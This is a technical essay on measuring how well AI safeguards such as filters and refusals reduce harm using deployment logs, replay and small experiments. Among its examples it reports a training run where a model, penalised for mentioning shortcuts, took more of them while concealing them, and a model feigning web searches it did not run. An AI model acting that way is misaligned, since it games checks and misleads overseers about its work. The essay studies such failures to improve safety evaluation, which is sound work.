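Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, where the true effect was either 0 or 1. Over eight settings, the average absolute bias was 0.08 to 0.56 for the outcome model alone and 0.002 to 0.11 for the full method. The outcome model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in at most 2% of runs, compared with 57% to 87% for the full method, which is much better but still too low. In raw data on real complaints to a financial regulator, polite complaints were 4 percentage points less likely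 to get a timely response. After adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was a 20-point increase in that chance.

The method can help with a safeguard only where the filter reacts to something unrelated to harm. For example, a filter might trigger on "how do I kill a Python process" but not on "how do I stop a Python process". The two questions are equally harmless, so their predicted outcomes are the same and they can be compared to estimate the safeguard's effect. When a request triggers the filter because it is dangerous, the feature that determines treatment is also the confounder. Discarding that feature would bring back the bias, while keeping it leaves no overlap between treated and untreated requests. The method would therefore show how the safeguard affects harmless requests that trigger the filter, but not how much harm it prevents.

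### Balance checks that pass anyway

In the log with two untreated risky prompts, risky prompts make up 20% of each group after weighting. The SMD and the KS statistic for the risk column are therefore both zero, even though the two untreated prompts represent 2,000. Trimming also balances the column perfectly, because it removes the risky prompts from both groups.

Coarse covariates can hide a complete lack of overlap. Suppose 10% of prompts in each weighted group are about cybersecurity. Half of those in the treated group ask for working attack code, but none in the untreated group do, because the filter always catches such requests. If the log records only the topic, the check passes. If requests for attack code lead to harm 40% of the time without the safeguard and other prompts 1% of the time, the estimate is biased by about 2 percentage points.

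An auditor can find such gaps with a few other diagnostics:

- **Histograms of the propensity score**, drawn separately for treated and untreated prompts, show ranges where one group is missing. They depend on the model, though. Zivich and colleagues found that a random forest gave moderate scores for their empty group when each leaf had to contain at least ten people, but could give a score of exactly 1 when the minimum was five. The auditor should try more than one setting.
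- **The largest weights**, as a share of the group's total, show whether a few prompts decide the result. In the example, each of the two risky prompts carries 10% of the untreated group's weight.
- **The effective sample size by prompt type** shows where the evidence is thin. It is 6,000 for the untreated ordinary prompts and 2 for the risky ones.
- **A plain count of untreated prompts by type** catches groups that are completely empty, which the overall effective sample size misses.

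Analysts can also check that they are interpolating rather than extrapolating by testing whether each treated prompt lies within the range of the untreated prompts. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes a formal version that requires each treated unit to be inside the smallest convex shape containing all the untreated ones. Few datasets pass with even a moderate number of covariates, so this check suits a handful of risk scores better than an embedding.

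All these diagnostics need prompt types finer than those the weights already balance. The quickest way to find the missing types is probably to read a sample of the treated prompts that have no close untreated neighbour.

### Comparing prompts on either side of a cut-off

When a filter has a fixed cut-off, the analyst can use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above the cut-off with cases just below it. If the cut-off is 0.8, a prompt scoring 0.801 is much like one scoring 0.799, but only the first gets the safeguard. If the rate of harm drops suddenly at 0.8, the safeguard is the likely cause. The method works without overlap, but only if the rate of harm without the safeguard would change smoothly across the cut-off.

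*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this method to Facebook. The data covered 412 million public comments by adults in the United States over three months. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one cut-off and deleted those above a higher one, with a warning to the author.

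The rule had exceptions, since user reports could remove a comment below the cut-off and other systems could spare one above it. The study therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the method:

effect at the cut-off = jump in the average outcome / jump in the share treated

In an invented example, if the share of deleted comments rose from 20% to 70% at the cut-off and later violations fell by 0.06 per user, the effect of a deletion would be −0.06 / 0.5, or −0.12. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked at comments with scores within 0.05 of each cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave more weight to those closest to it. A wider window would include comments that are less comparable, while a narrower one would make the estimate noisier.

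The table shows how deletion affected what happened next. "Interventions" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. Short threads had at most 20 comments at the time.

| Outcome | Effect of deletion (95% interval) | Average just below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions against first-time offenders, 7 days | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | 0.23 |
| Comments by first-time offenders, 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | 13 |
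| Later interventions in short threads | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | 1.5 |
| Later comments in short threads | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | 27.7 |

Deleting a comment roughly halved later interventions against first-time offenders, and that effect persisted over 28 days. Deletion also reduced their commenting, but this effect faded and was no longer significant after three weeks. In longer threads, deletion had no significant effect. Hiding a comment had no significant effect in any setting, even though those samples were several times larger.

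Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also checked the design by repeating the analysis on outcomes from before the comment, which deletion could not have changed. They found no significant jumps. This is equivalent to a balance check at the cut-off. Small changes to the width of the window made little difference. The number of comments did not change suddenly at the cut-off either. It might have if users had reworded their comments to score just below it.

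Rewording is a bigger threat for a language model's filter, because a user who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until it gets through. This would leave a surplus of determined users just below the cut-off. An auditor should plot the number of prompts at each score and could restrict the comparison to the first attempt in each conversation.

Regression discontinuity's main limitation is that it measures the effect only at the cut-off. Suppose a filter halves the rate of harm at every score, and the rate without it is 5% at the cut-off of 0.8 but 40% at a score of 0.99. The method would find a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, although the reduction for the most dangerous prompts is 20 points. The estimate also depends on what happens just below the cut-off. In the Facebook study, comments just below the deletion cut-off were usually hidden, so the study compared deletion with hiding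 rather than with leaving the comment alone.

Many safeguards combine several inputs, such as a risk score and the age of the account, so they have no single cut-off. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, extend the method to any known rule that the analyst can run. For each case, the analyst draws many random points from a small region around its inputs, runs the rule on each, and records how often it recommends treatment. The analyst drops cases where the rule always or never recommends treatment, because they are far from the boundary, and estimates the effect from the remaining cases, controlling for the recorded share.

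Narita and Yata used this method on a rule that decided which American hospitals could receive COVID-19 relief funds. With an ordinary regression, they estimated that each additional million dollars led to 5.58 more COVID-19 patients in hospital. Their estimates near the rule's boundary ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, and they concluded that the money had little or no effect. The method suits a rule with a few numerical inputs. It would be much harder to apply to the text of a prompt, because a small random change to the text may produce nonsense.

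Changing the cut-off can provide evidence about a range of scores rather than a single one. If an operator lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7, prompts that score between those values don't receive the safeguard before the change but do afterwards. An analyst can weight these prompts to make the two periods comparable, provided that users and the model stayed much the same. Prompts above 0.9 receive the safeguard in both periods, so the log still has no untreated prompts to compare them with.

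## Hidden causes, repeated attempts and faulty measurement

The estimated effect of the safeguard can be wrong even when the log contains plenty of treated and untreated prompts of every recorded kind and the weights match them perfectly. The SMD and the KS statistic compare only recorded covariates, so both can be zero when an unrecorded cause differs between the groups, when one prompt affects another, or when the outcome label is faulty.

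Passing the balance checks therefore doesn't show that the log records every confounder. Linden states that balance on measured covariates cannot rule out unmeasured confounding, and in their simulation study Markoulidakis and colleagues list a proper set of covariates as a requirement separate from adequate balance. In their tutorial, Markoulidakis and colleagues write that nobody can formally test for unobserved confounding. Passing the checks doesn't make a result causal, though a reader could infer that it does from the tutorial's previous step, where they advise analysts whose weights fail the checks to report associations rather than causal effects.

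### Unrecorded intent and account history

Operators often know things about an account that the log doesn't record. Suppose that half of the 2,000 risky prompts in the invented log come from accounts with earlier warnings, and that the operator applied the safeguard to more of these prompts than of the other half. The log has a column for risky prompts but none for warnings.

| Source of risky prompts | Treated | Harmful outputs, treated | Untreated | Harmful outputs, untreated |
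|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with warnings | 900 | 135 (15%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Other accounts | 600 | 30 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 1,500 | 165 (11%) | 500 | 70 (14%) |

The safeguard halves the rate of harm for both kinds of account, an average reduction of 10 percentage points. An analyst who can't see the warnings would estimate a reduction of only 3 points. With the ordinary prompts included, the estimated ATE would be −1.0 points instead of −2.4, even though the SMD and the KS statistic for the risk column are both zero.

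If all the ordinary prompts come from accounts without warnings, those accounts make up 96% of the weighted untreated group and 88% of the weighted treated group. If the operator had recorded warnings, the analyst would have found an SMD of 0.30 but a KS statistic of only 0.08, so the KS check at its usual limit would still have missed this confounder.

The safeguard looks less effective than it is here because the operator applied it to the worst accounts. The bias goes the other way when customers choose the safeguard themselves. A school that switches on a strict filter probably has users who seldom ask for attack code, so comparing the school with other customers would overstate the filter's effect.

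A hidden cause can also affect how people judge a response. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it, and then rates its summaries more favourably. They point out that adjusting for both the prompt and the response doesn't remove this bias, because different users may rate the same text differently. Similarly, a worried parent may switch on a filter and also report more of the responses their child receives. If user reports are used to measure the outcome, the filter would look less effective than it is. An auditor can avoid this particular problem by having an independent judge label the text without knowing who received it.

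### A launch that coincides with another change

Operators often release several changes together. Suppose an operator switches on a safeguard for everyone on the day it releases a new version of the model. The old model produced harmful outputs for 4.8% of prompts. The new one would produce them for 4.0% without the safeguard, and the safeguard halves that to 2.0%. Comparing the periods before and after the launch gives a reduction of 2.8 percentage points, of which the model update caused 0.8.

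Weighting can't separate the effect of the safeguard's launch from the effect of the update. The update changed the responses and not the prompts, so the prompts from before and after the launch may match perfectly on topic, length and risk score.

The bias can go in either direction. If someone publishes a new jailbreak in the week the safeguard launches, harm may rise and make the safeguard look weaker than it is. A change in users can alter the safeguard's effect as well as the starting rate of harm. For example, Kireyev found that a refusal by the same version of GPT-4o lowered continuation more than twice as much in general traffic as in risky traffic. An estimate from one month may therefore not apply to the next, even if the model and the safeguard stay the same.

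### Blocked users who try again

Suppose 1,000 users each send one risky request. Without a safeguard, 200 get a harmful response and nobody tries again. With the safeguard, 100 of those 200 still get the harmful response and the other 100 are blocked. Each blocked user rephrases the request up to twice, with a 50% chance of success each time, so another 50 succeed on the second attempt and 25 on the third.

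| What the analyst counts | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| All prompts | 20% | 15.2% | −4.8 points |
| Users who ever get a harmful response | 20% | 17.5% | −2.5 points |

Each of the three rows is correct for a different question. An auditor who wants to know the safeguard's effect on how many people obtained something harmful needs the last row. The first row overstates that effect fourfold, and counting all prompts also overstates it because failed attempts add harmless entries to the treated group.

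Statisticians call it interference when the treatment of one prompt changes the outcome of another. Interference can also affect the untreated group. Suppose the log has 1,000 users with the safeguard and 1,000 similar users without it. The safeguard blocks 100 users on their first attempt, and 40 of them get a harmful response by opening a second account that doesn't have it. The log counts those 40 requests in the group without the safeguard, so it shows harm for 10% of requests with the safeguard and 23.1% without it (240 of 1,040), a difference of 13.1 points. But 140 of the 1,000 users with the safeguard obtained a harmful response, compared with the 200 who would have done so without it, so the actual reduction was 6 points.

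In *RAW*, the estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo was positive, meaning that refused users seemed more likely to continue. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who made repeated attempts. When the analysis matched refused prompts only with prompts from other users, the estimate fell to +1.9 points (95% interval −3.5 to +7.3).

Repeated prompts also make estimates look more precise than they are. If each user sends m prompts and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor of:

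1 + (m − 1) × ρ

When all of a user's prompts are in the same group, correlation between those prompts increases the variance of the estimated effect. With 50 prompts per user and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 5.9 times what it would be if the prompts were independent, so a million prompts give about as much information as 170,000 independent ones.

Grouping by user can raise the standard error much more in real logs, because a few users send a large share of the prompts. The GPT-3.5-turbo analysis covered 29,936 risky conversations from 10,130 users, or about three each. If every user had sent exactly three, grouping could have raised the standard error by a factor of at most 1.7. The actual factor was 6.55, so the data are only about as informative as 700 independent conversations. The likely reason is a few very active users, or internet addresses that many people share.

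Grouping by user widens the interval to a realistic size but does not change the estimate. As Kireyev notes, it corrects the standard errors but not the interference.

### Covariates from later in the conversation

A safeguard that acts on the first message changes what the user writes next. In the GPT-3.5-turbo data, 17.3% of the non-empty messages after a refusal used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 4.6% after an answer. The risk score of the second message is therefore partly a result of the refusal, and an analyst who balances the groups on that score can remove some of the safeguard's effect from the estimate.

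Suppose a safeguard steers users towards safer questions, reducing the share of follow-up messages that are risky from 80% to 40%. Risky follow-ups lead to harm 20% of the time and safe ones 1% of the time, whatever happened earlier. The safeguard therefore lowers the rate of harm from 16.2% to 8.6%. But if the analyst weights the groups to have the same share of risky follow-ups, the estimated effect is zero.

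A balance check can lead an analyst into this mistake. An analyst who adds follow-up risk to the balance table will find a KS statistic of 0.40 and adjust the weights to remove it. The table will then show perfect balance, but the estimate of the safeguard's effect will be wrong.

Restricting the analysis to conversations that continue can create bias even without adjusting for any variables. Suppose that, both with and without the safeguard, half the users are curious and half are determined, and the log doesn't record which. Curious users who continue get a harmful later response 2% of the time, and determined ones 20% of the time. Without the safeguard everyone continues, so the overall rate is 11%. With it, all the determined users continue after a refusal but only a fifth of the curious ones do, so the rate among those who remain is 17%. The safeguard appears to make later responses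 more harmful, even though it reduced the number of conversations with a harmful later response from 110 to 102 per 1,000 started.

*RAW* avoids this problem by using an outcome that every conversation has, namely whether the user sends another message. Kireyev doesn't estimate effects on later turns, because by then the refused and answered conversations have different histories.

Account history is harder to handle because it can be both a cause and a result of treatment. A block in April may lead to a warning in May, and the warning may lead the operator to keep the safeguard on in June. The analyst must then calculate separate weights for each month, using only what happened before that month's decision, and multiply them together.

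### When the monitor also labels the outcome

Many operators measure harm with the same monitor that triggers the safeguard, or with a similar one. If the safeguard changes how easily the monitor detects harm, the recorded rate can move without any change in the true rate:

recorded rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the safeguard is a new refusal policy, and that it teaches the model to present the same dangerous instructions as fiction. Among 10,000 prompts without the policy, 480 lead to harmful outputs, and the monitor detects 80% of them. Among 10,000 matching prompts with the policy, 480 again do, but the monitor detects only half because the wording is milder. The log therefore records 384 harmful outputs without the policy and 240 with it, a fall of 37.5%, even though the true number is unchanged.

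The first row of the table gives this example as percentages, and the other rows show cases where detection rises or stays the same. None of the rows includes false alarms.

| | True harm, without and with | Detected, without and with | Recorded harm, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection falls | 4.8%, 4.8% | 80%, 50% | 3.84%, 2.40% |
| Detection rises | 4.8%, 2.4% | 40%, 90% | 1.92%, 2.16% |
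| Detection stays the same | 4.8%, 2.4% | 60%, 60% | 2.88%, 1.44% |

In the second row, the operator reviews guarded accounts more closely, so a safeguard that halves harm appears to increase it slightly. In the third row, the monitor misses the same share of harm in both groups, so the estimated reduction is too small in percentage points, but the ratio is correct.

False alarms matter more when harm is rare. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest, there are about ten false alarms for every harmful output. A fall in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.8% would then lower recorded harm by about 0.2 percentage points, twice the true rate of harm.

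Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case in which a measure fell while the behaviour did not. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

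If the signs in the solutions are proportional to the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 but only 80 of the 126, so the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted the relevant terms would have reported a large improvement, and one who counted openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a small one, even though the model was taking more shortcuts. The penalty may not have caused the 26% rise, since models can also learn more shortcuts in ordinary training.

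The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of outputs from both groups, without telling them which group each output came from. The sample has to include outputs that the monitor passed, because the missed harm is among them. Estimating the missed harm precisely takes a lot of labelling. In the example, the monitor passed 9,760 outputs from the treated group, and 240 of them were harmful. A sample of 400 would contain about ten harmful outputs, but by chance it could easily contain four or sixteen, so the auditor could estimate anywhere from about 100 to 390 missed harmful outputs.

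A cheaper check is to have a second model review the same replies. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how long chatbots keep referring a suicidal user to help when the user repeatedly declines. A model acting as judge ended each test conversation at the first reply without a referral. A second model found referrals in 209 of 1,831 such replies (11.4%). To see whether these possible misses mattered, the researchers credited each affected conversation with one more declined referral. No chatbot's average changed by more than 0.21, and the ranking stayed almost the same. That adjustment may be too small, because a chatbot whose referral the judge missed might have kept making referrals for several more turns.

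An auditor of a safeguard should compare the miss rates of the treated and untreated groups, because a high miss rate that is equal in both groups distorts the estimated effect less than a low one that differs between them.

### One name for several safeguards

An estimated effect applies to the mixture of safeguard versions in the log. Suppose a safeguard blocks half of the treated risky prompts, which lowers harm by 15 points, and adds a warning to the other half, which lowers it by 5. The average effect is −10 points. If the operator later blocks only a tenth of risky prompts and adds warnings to the rest, the effect becomes −6 points, although the safeguard still has the same name. The old estimate then overstates the reduction in harm, whereas it would have understated it if the operator had shifted towards blocking.

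In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Each gender edit also changed the wording, which alone could explain most of the result. Similarly, a safeguard that adds safety instructions to every prompt also makes every prompt longer, and the extra text may change the responses regardless of its content.

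Yang and colleagues list three ways to deal with multiple versions of a treatment. A researcher can define the treatment more narrowly, show that its effect is stable across versions, or estimate an average over versions and state clearly what it averages over. An auditor can use the first two only if the log records which version handled each prompt. *RAW* takes the third approach. Kireyev estimates the average effect of the refusals a model actually gives, which suits an operator who can decide whether the model refuses but not how it words the refusal.

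### What can be done without an experiment

No single remedy covers all these failures. The table gives the likely direction of each bias and the most useful response.

| Failure | Likely bias | Most useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden intent or history | Safeguard looks worse if aimed at riskier users | Sensitivity analysis and negative controls |
| Launch coincides with another change | Either direction | Placebo periods and accounts without the safeguard |
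| Blocked users try again | Safeguard looks better if the analyst counts prompts | Analysis by user |
| Adjustment for later turns | Effect shrinks, or either direction | Use only covariates from before treatment |
| Monitor supplies the label | Safeguard looks better if detection falls | Independent labels for both groups |
| Several versions | Depends on the new mixture | Separate estimates for each version |

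### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. For a hidden yes/no feature that raises the rate of harm by the same amount for every kind of prompt:

true ATT = estimated ATT − (increase in harm from the feature) × (its share among treated prompts − its share among untreated prompts)

The shares are those after weighting, and the increase in harm is the one without the safeguard. In the original invented log, the estimated ATT is −4.57 points. For the true effect to be zero, the hidden feature would have to be more common among untreated prompts, by one of these combinations:

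| Extra share among untreated prompts | Increase in harm needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 46 points |
| 20 points | 23 points |
| 40 points | 11 points |

The log's risk column gives a benchmark for these numbers. Risky prompts are 19 points more likely to lead to harm than ordinary ones, and before weighting their share of the treated group was 35 points higher than their share of the untreated group. Leaving out the risk column would therefore cause 6.68 points of bias. To cancel the estimated effect, a hidden feature would need to cause about two thirds as much bias in the opposite direction, which would require that the more dangerous prompts tended to go unguarded. That is unlikely if the operator was trying to cover the most dangerous users.

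The log is much better evidence that the safeguard reduces harm than of the size of the reduction. If a hidden feature half as strong as risk acted in the same direction, the true ATT would be −7.9 points.

The 95% interval for the ATT is about −6.2 to −2.9 points, so a hidden feature less than half as strong as the risk column could make the result statistically insignificant.

The measure Γ in *RAW* serves a similar purpose for matched pairs. Suppose an auditor finds 200 pairs in which exactly one response was harmful, and in 140 of them the harmful response was the one without the safeguard. If the responses in each pair are otherwise alike and the safeguard does nothing, each has a 50% chance of being the harmful one. A hidden cause that multiplies the odds of treatment by Γ within a pair could raise that chance for the response without the safeguard to as much as Γ / (1 + Γ). At Γ =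 1.8 this is 64%, which would produce a count of 140 or more about 5% of the time. A hidden cause of that strength could therefore explain the result, provided it also predicted harm almost perfectly. Kireyev regards values below 1.5 as only suggestive, so 1.8 would be modest evidence.

Neither calculation accounts for repeated attempts or faulty measurement. A result can remain after allowing for a very strong hypothetical confounder and still be wrong because the monitor missed more harm in one group than in the other.

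### Outcomes the safeguard cannot affect

Negative-control outcomes, which the treatment should not affect, can reveal hidden confounding that balance checks miss. In *Risk of aortic aneurysm or dissection following use of fluoroquinolones*, Janetzki, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared antibiotics in 14 medical databases. They matched patients on propensity scores built from more than 10,000 covariates and used 50 negative-control outcomes.

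In the comparison with cephalosporins, a group of antibiotics, 12 databases passed the overlap check and had an SMD below 0.1 for every covariate chosen in advance. Three of the 12 still failed on the negative controls, where Janetzki and colleagues allowed an expected error of up to 0.25 in the logarithm of the hazard ratio, or about 28% in the relative rate. In the comparison with trimethoprim, another antibiotic, all seven databases that passed the balance check also passed the negative controls. Good balance therefore often indicated low bias in this study, but did not guarantee it.

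If a filter looks only for cyberattacks, an auditor could use fraud, harassment and harmful medical advice as controls. If prompts with the filter led to 0.6 points more fraud than matching prompts without it, the filter could not be the cause, so the users with the filter were probably riskier in some unrecorded way.

The auditor shouldn't subtract 0.6 points from the estimate for cyberattacks, because the hidden difference may affect the two kinds of harm by different amounts. A control is also useful only if the hidden cause affects it too. Users who intend to break into computers may behave like everyone else when they ask about medicine, and then the medical control would not reveal the bias.

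### Dates when the safeguard did not exist

In a placebo-period test, the analyst runs the same analysis on data from before the launch, so any estimated effect must come from bias or chance. Suppose that in the month before a staged rollout, accounts that were about to get the safeguard had a weighted rate of harm 1.1 points higher than the rest. After the launch, their rate is 3.4 points lower than the rest. If the gap would have stayed the same without the safeguard, the effect of the safeguard is −3.4 − 1.1, or −4.5 points.

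This corrects for stable differences between accounts, including unrecorded differences in intent. It doesn't correct for a model update that reaches only the guarded accounts on launch day. It can also mislead if the operator chose accounts because of a recent burst of misuse. Their rate of harm might have fallen without any safeguard, which would make the safeguard look better than it is.

When everyone gets the safeguard on the same day, the analyst can try placebo dates instead, pretending that the launch happened in each of the previous 20 weeks in turn and estimating the change each time. If the rate of harm often moved by 0.5 points when nothing was launched, a fall of 0.6 points at the real launch is weak evidence that the safeguard worked.

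### Counting users instead of prompts

To account for repeated attempts, the analyst can use one row per user. The treatment is whether the safeguard was active for the account at the start of a week, the covariates all come from before that week, and the outcome is whether the user obtained a harmful response at any time that week. In the example of the 1,000 users who rephrase their requests, this gives the reduction of 2.5 points. The analyst also does not need to adjust for later prompts, because everything the user does after the start of the week is part of the outcome.

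The analysis depends on how well the operator can recognise a user. Someone who opens a second account counts as two people, and an office that shares one internet address may count as one person. Operators can combine accounts that share a payment method or an organisation, but determined attackers will avoid such links. If many blocked users move to unguarded accounts, the analyst has to compare larger units that people rarely move between, such as whole organisations. There are far fewer such units than prompts, so the margin of error will be much wider.

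## Replaying prompts and randomising a small share of traffic

A developer can measure how a safeguard changes a model's outputs by replaying the logged prompts, which means running each one offline with and without the safeguard. Both groups then contain the same prompts, so no confounder can differ between them, whether or not the log recorded it, and the developer may not need weights or balance checks.

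Replay also solves the lack of overlap. If a filter catches every request for attack code, the log contains no unguarded response to such a request, but the developer can generate one offline, where no user will see it. In the version of the invented log where the operator covered every risky prompt, weighting gave an estimate of +1.4 points. Replaying the same 10,000 prompts with and without the safeguard would estimate the true effect of −2.4 points with a margin of error of about 0.5 points. Running each prompt ten times in each condition would reduce the margin to about 0.15 points.

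Replay works, and is better than weighting, when three conditions hold. The outcome must be a property of a single response, such as whether it contains working attack code. The developer must have stored everything the model read, including hidden instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and settings. The developer must also still have the old model and be able to run it without the safeguard, which for a trained refusal policy means having a version of the model without that training.

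### How accurate replay is in practice

The largest published test of replay changed the model rather than a safeguard. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI models. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next response, and used an AI grader to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Once the newer model was in use, they applied the same grader to its real traffic.

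Over 60 comparisons, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay usually predicted the direction of the change. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2.

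To find the source of such errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The prompts and the model were the same as in the real traffic, so any difference had to come from the replay environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

A developer can use the same check on a safeguard by replaying the guarded condition and comparing the results with the log. To estimate the safeguard's effect, the developer should compare replays with and without it. Suppose the replay environment lacks web search, which halves the rate of harmful outputs. In the invented log, the replayed rates would be 2.4% without the safeguard and 1.2% with it, so the safeguard would still appear to halve harm. But if the developer compared the replayed 2.4% with the 2.4% in a log where every prompt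 had the safeguard, the safeguard would seem to have no effect.

A plain sample provides too few prompts to detect very rare harms reliably. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the prompts most likely to lead to harm and then correcting for it. The developer can use weights for this correction, and doesn't have to estimate the sampling probabilities because it chose them.

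### What replay cannot answer

Replay can't show how users would react to a different response. If a user sent a second message after getting an answer, the log doesn't contain the message they would have sent after a refusal. A developer can have another model play the user, but the result depends on how well it imitates people who are trying to get around a refusal. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more than one turn. This is only weak evidence that one turn is enough for testing safeguards, because a refusal probably changes the user's next message much more than a switch between two similar models does.

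Prompts are also difficult to replay for agents that act on live systems, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites, and an unguarded agent could do real damage during the test. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools instead, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with the coding agent Codex. They asked another model to tell the real records from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator also had the original record, the matching code, examples of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

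Outside auditors often can't replay prompts without the safeguards, because they have only a log, which doesn't let them generate new responses, or ordinary access to the model with its safeguards on. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested what outsiders could learn by replaying about 100,000 public WildChat conversations. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents, which are rare in WildChat's short and dated chats. All these rates describe models with their safeguards on, so an auditor could use them to estimate how often harm gets through but not how much the safeguards prevent. To estimate how much they prevent, the auditor needs the developer to provide an unguarded version or run the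 replay itself.

### A log, a small experiment and a simulator

If the outcome depends on the user as well as the text, replay needs help from an experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis study this case for a choice between models, and the same reasoning applies to a choice between having a safeguard and not having one. They combine three sources:

- a large log, in which users chose their own model
- a small experiment, in which chance chose the model
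- a simulator, which replays any model on any stored prompt.

Their theorem rests on five assumptions. The experiment must assign models to users at random. The simulator must write the same kinds of output as the real model, and the experiment must include outputs of those kinds. Given the prompt, the output and the user, the outcome must follow the same pattern in the log, in the experiment and in later use. Hidden facts about the user must not affect the output once the prompt and the model are fixed. The experiment's prompts must come from the population the analyst wants to describe.

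Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when prompt x got output m. The value of model a on prompt x is then:

value(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that the simulator writes for model a

The experiment assigned models at random, and the output depends only on the prompt and the model, so people who received a certain output do not differ on average from others who sent the same prompt. Their average rating is therefore a fair score for that output. The simulator then shows how often each model produces that output.

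For example, suppose users in the experiment rate a refusal 2 out of 7, a partial answer 5 and a full answer 6. In replay, the guarded model refuses 60% of the time, partially answers 30% of the time and fully answers 10% of the time, which gives an average rating of 3.3. The unguarded model's shares are 10%, 20% and 70%, for an average of 5.4. The safeguard therefore lowers the average rating by 2.1 points.

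The formula doesn't use the log, which can reduce random error but isn't needed to make the comparison valid. For any model that took part in the experiment, the plain average of its users' ratings is already unbiased, so Jin and Syrgkanis's claim that identification requires both the experiment and the simulator seems too strong. The simulator makes the estimate more precise, because each rating helps estimate the value of every model that writes similar outputs. The same reasoning should extend to a new version of a safeguard whose outputs resemble ones that users have already rated.

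### How much the log helped

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods of estimating the scores, which differ in how they use the log. Most of their results concern regret, the average score lost by picking the model that an estimate recommends instead of the best one. The table gives results across 48 settings for summaries of news articles. "Extra regret" is relative to the best method in each setting.

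| Method | Use of the log | Average rank | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | Fits log and experiment together, with the log's weight chosen by testing on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Log only | Fits the logged scores alone | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | None | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded correction | Starts from the log's predictions and corrects them with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
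| Pooled residual | Starts from the log's predictions and fits the remaining errors to both sources | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Learned representation | Learns a compact description of the texts from the log, then fits scores to the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The log was useful mainly when the experiment was very small. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 experimental ones, regret (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.0128 for the pooled fit and 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment alone was slightly better, with a regret of 0.0121 against 0.0128 for the pooled fit.

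In a semi-synthetic test, Jin and Syrgkanis set the true scores themselves and varied the strength of the confounding. The pooled fit had the lowest regret in 12 of 24 settings, the experiment alone in five, the log alone in four, the grounded correction in two and the pooled residual in one. The best method never led by more than 0.0021. With 100 experimental ratings and any confounding, at least one method that used the log beat the experiment alone with a 2,000-row log, but none did with a 20,000-row log. The experiment's result can't depend on the log, so the methods that used the log must have got worse as it grew. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the rule that a larger log does not remove confounding.

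The third test used patches that coding agents had written for real software problems. The learned representation did best, by 0.004, when the score depended only on how small and focused a patch was. It was 0.042 worse than the best log-based method when the score depended heavily on whether the patch fixed the problem. It described patches using features such as their size, which reveal little about whether a patch works.

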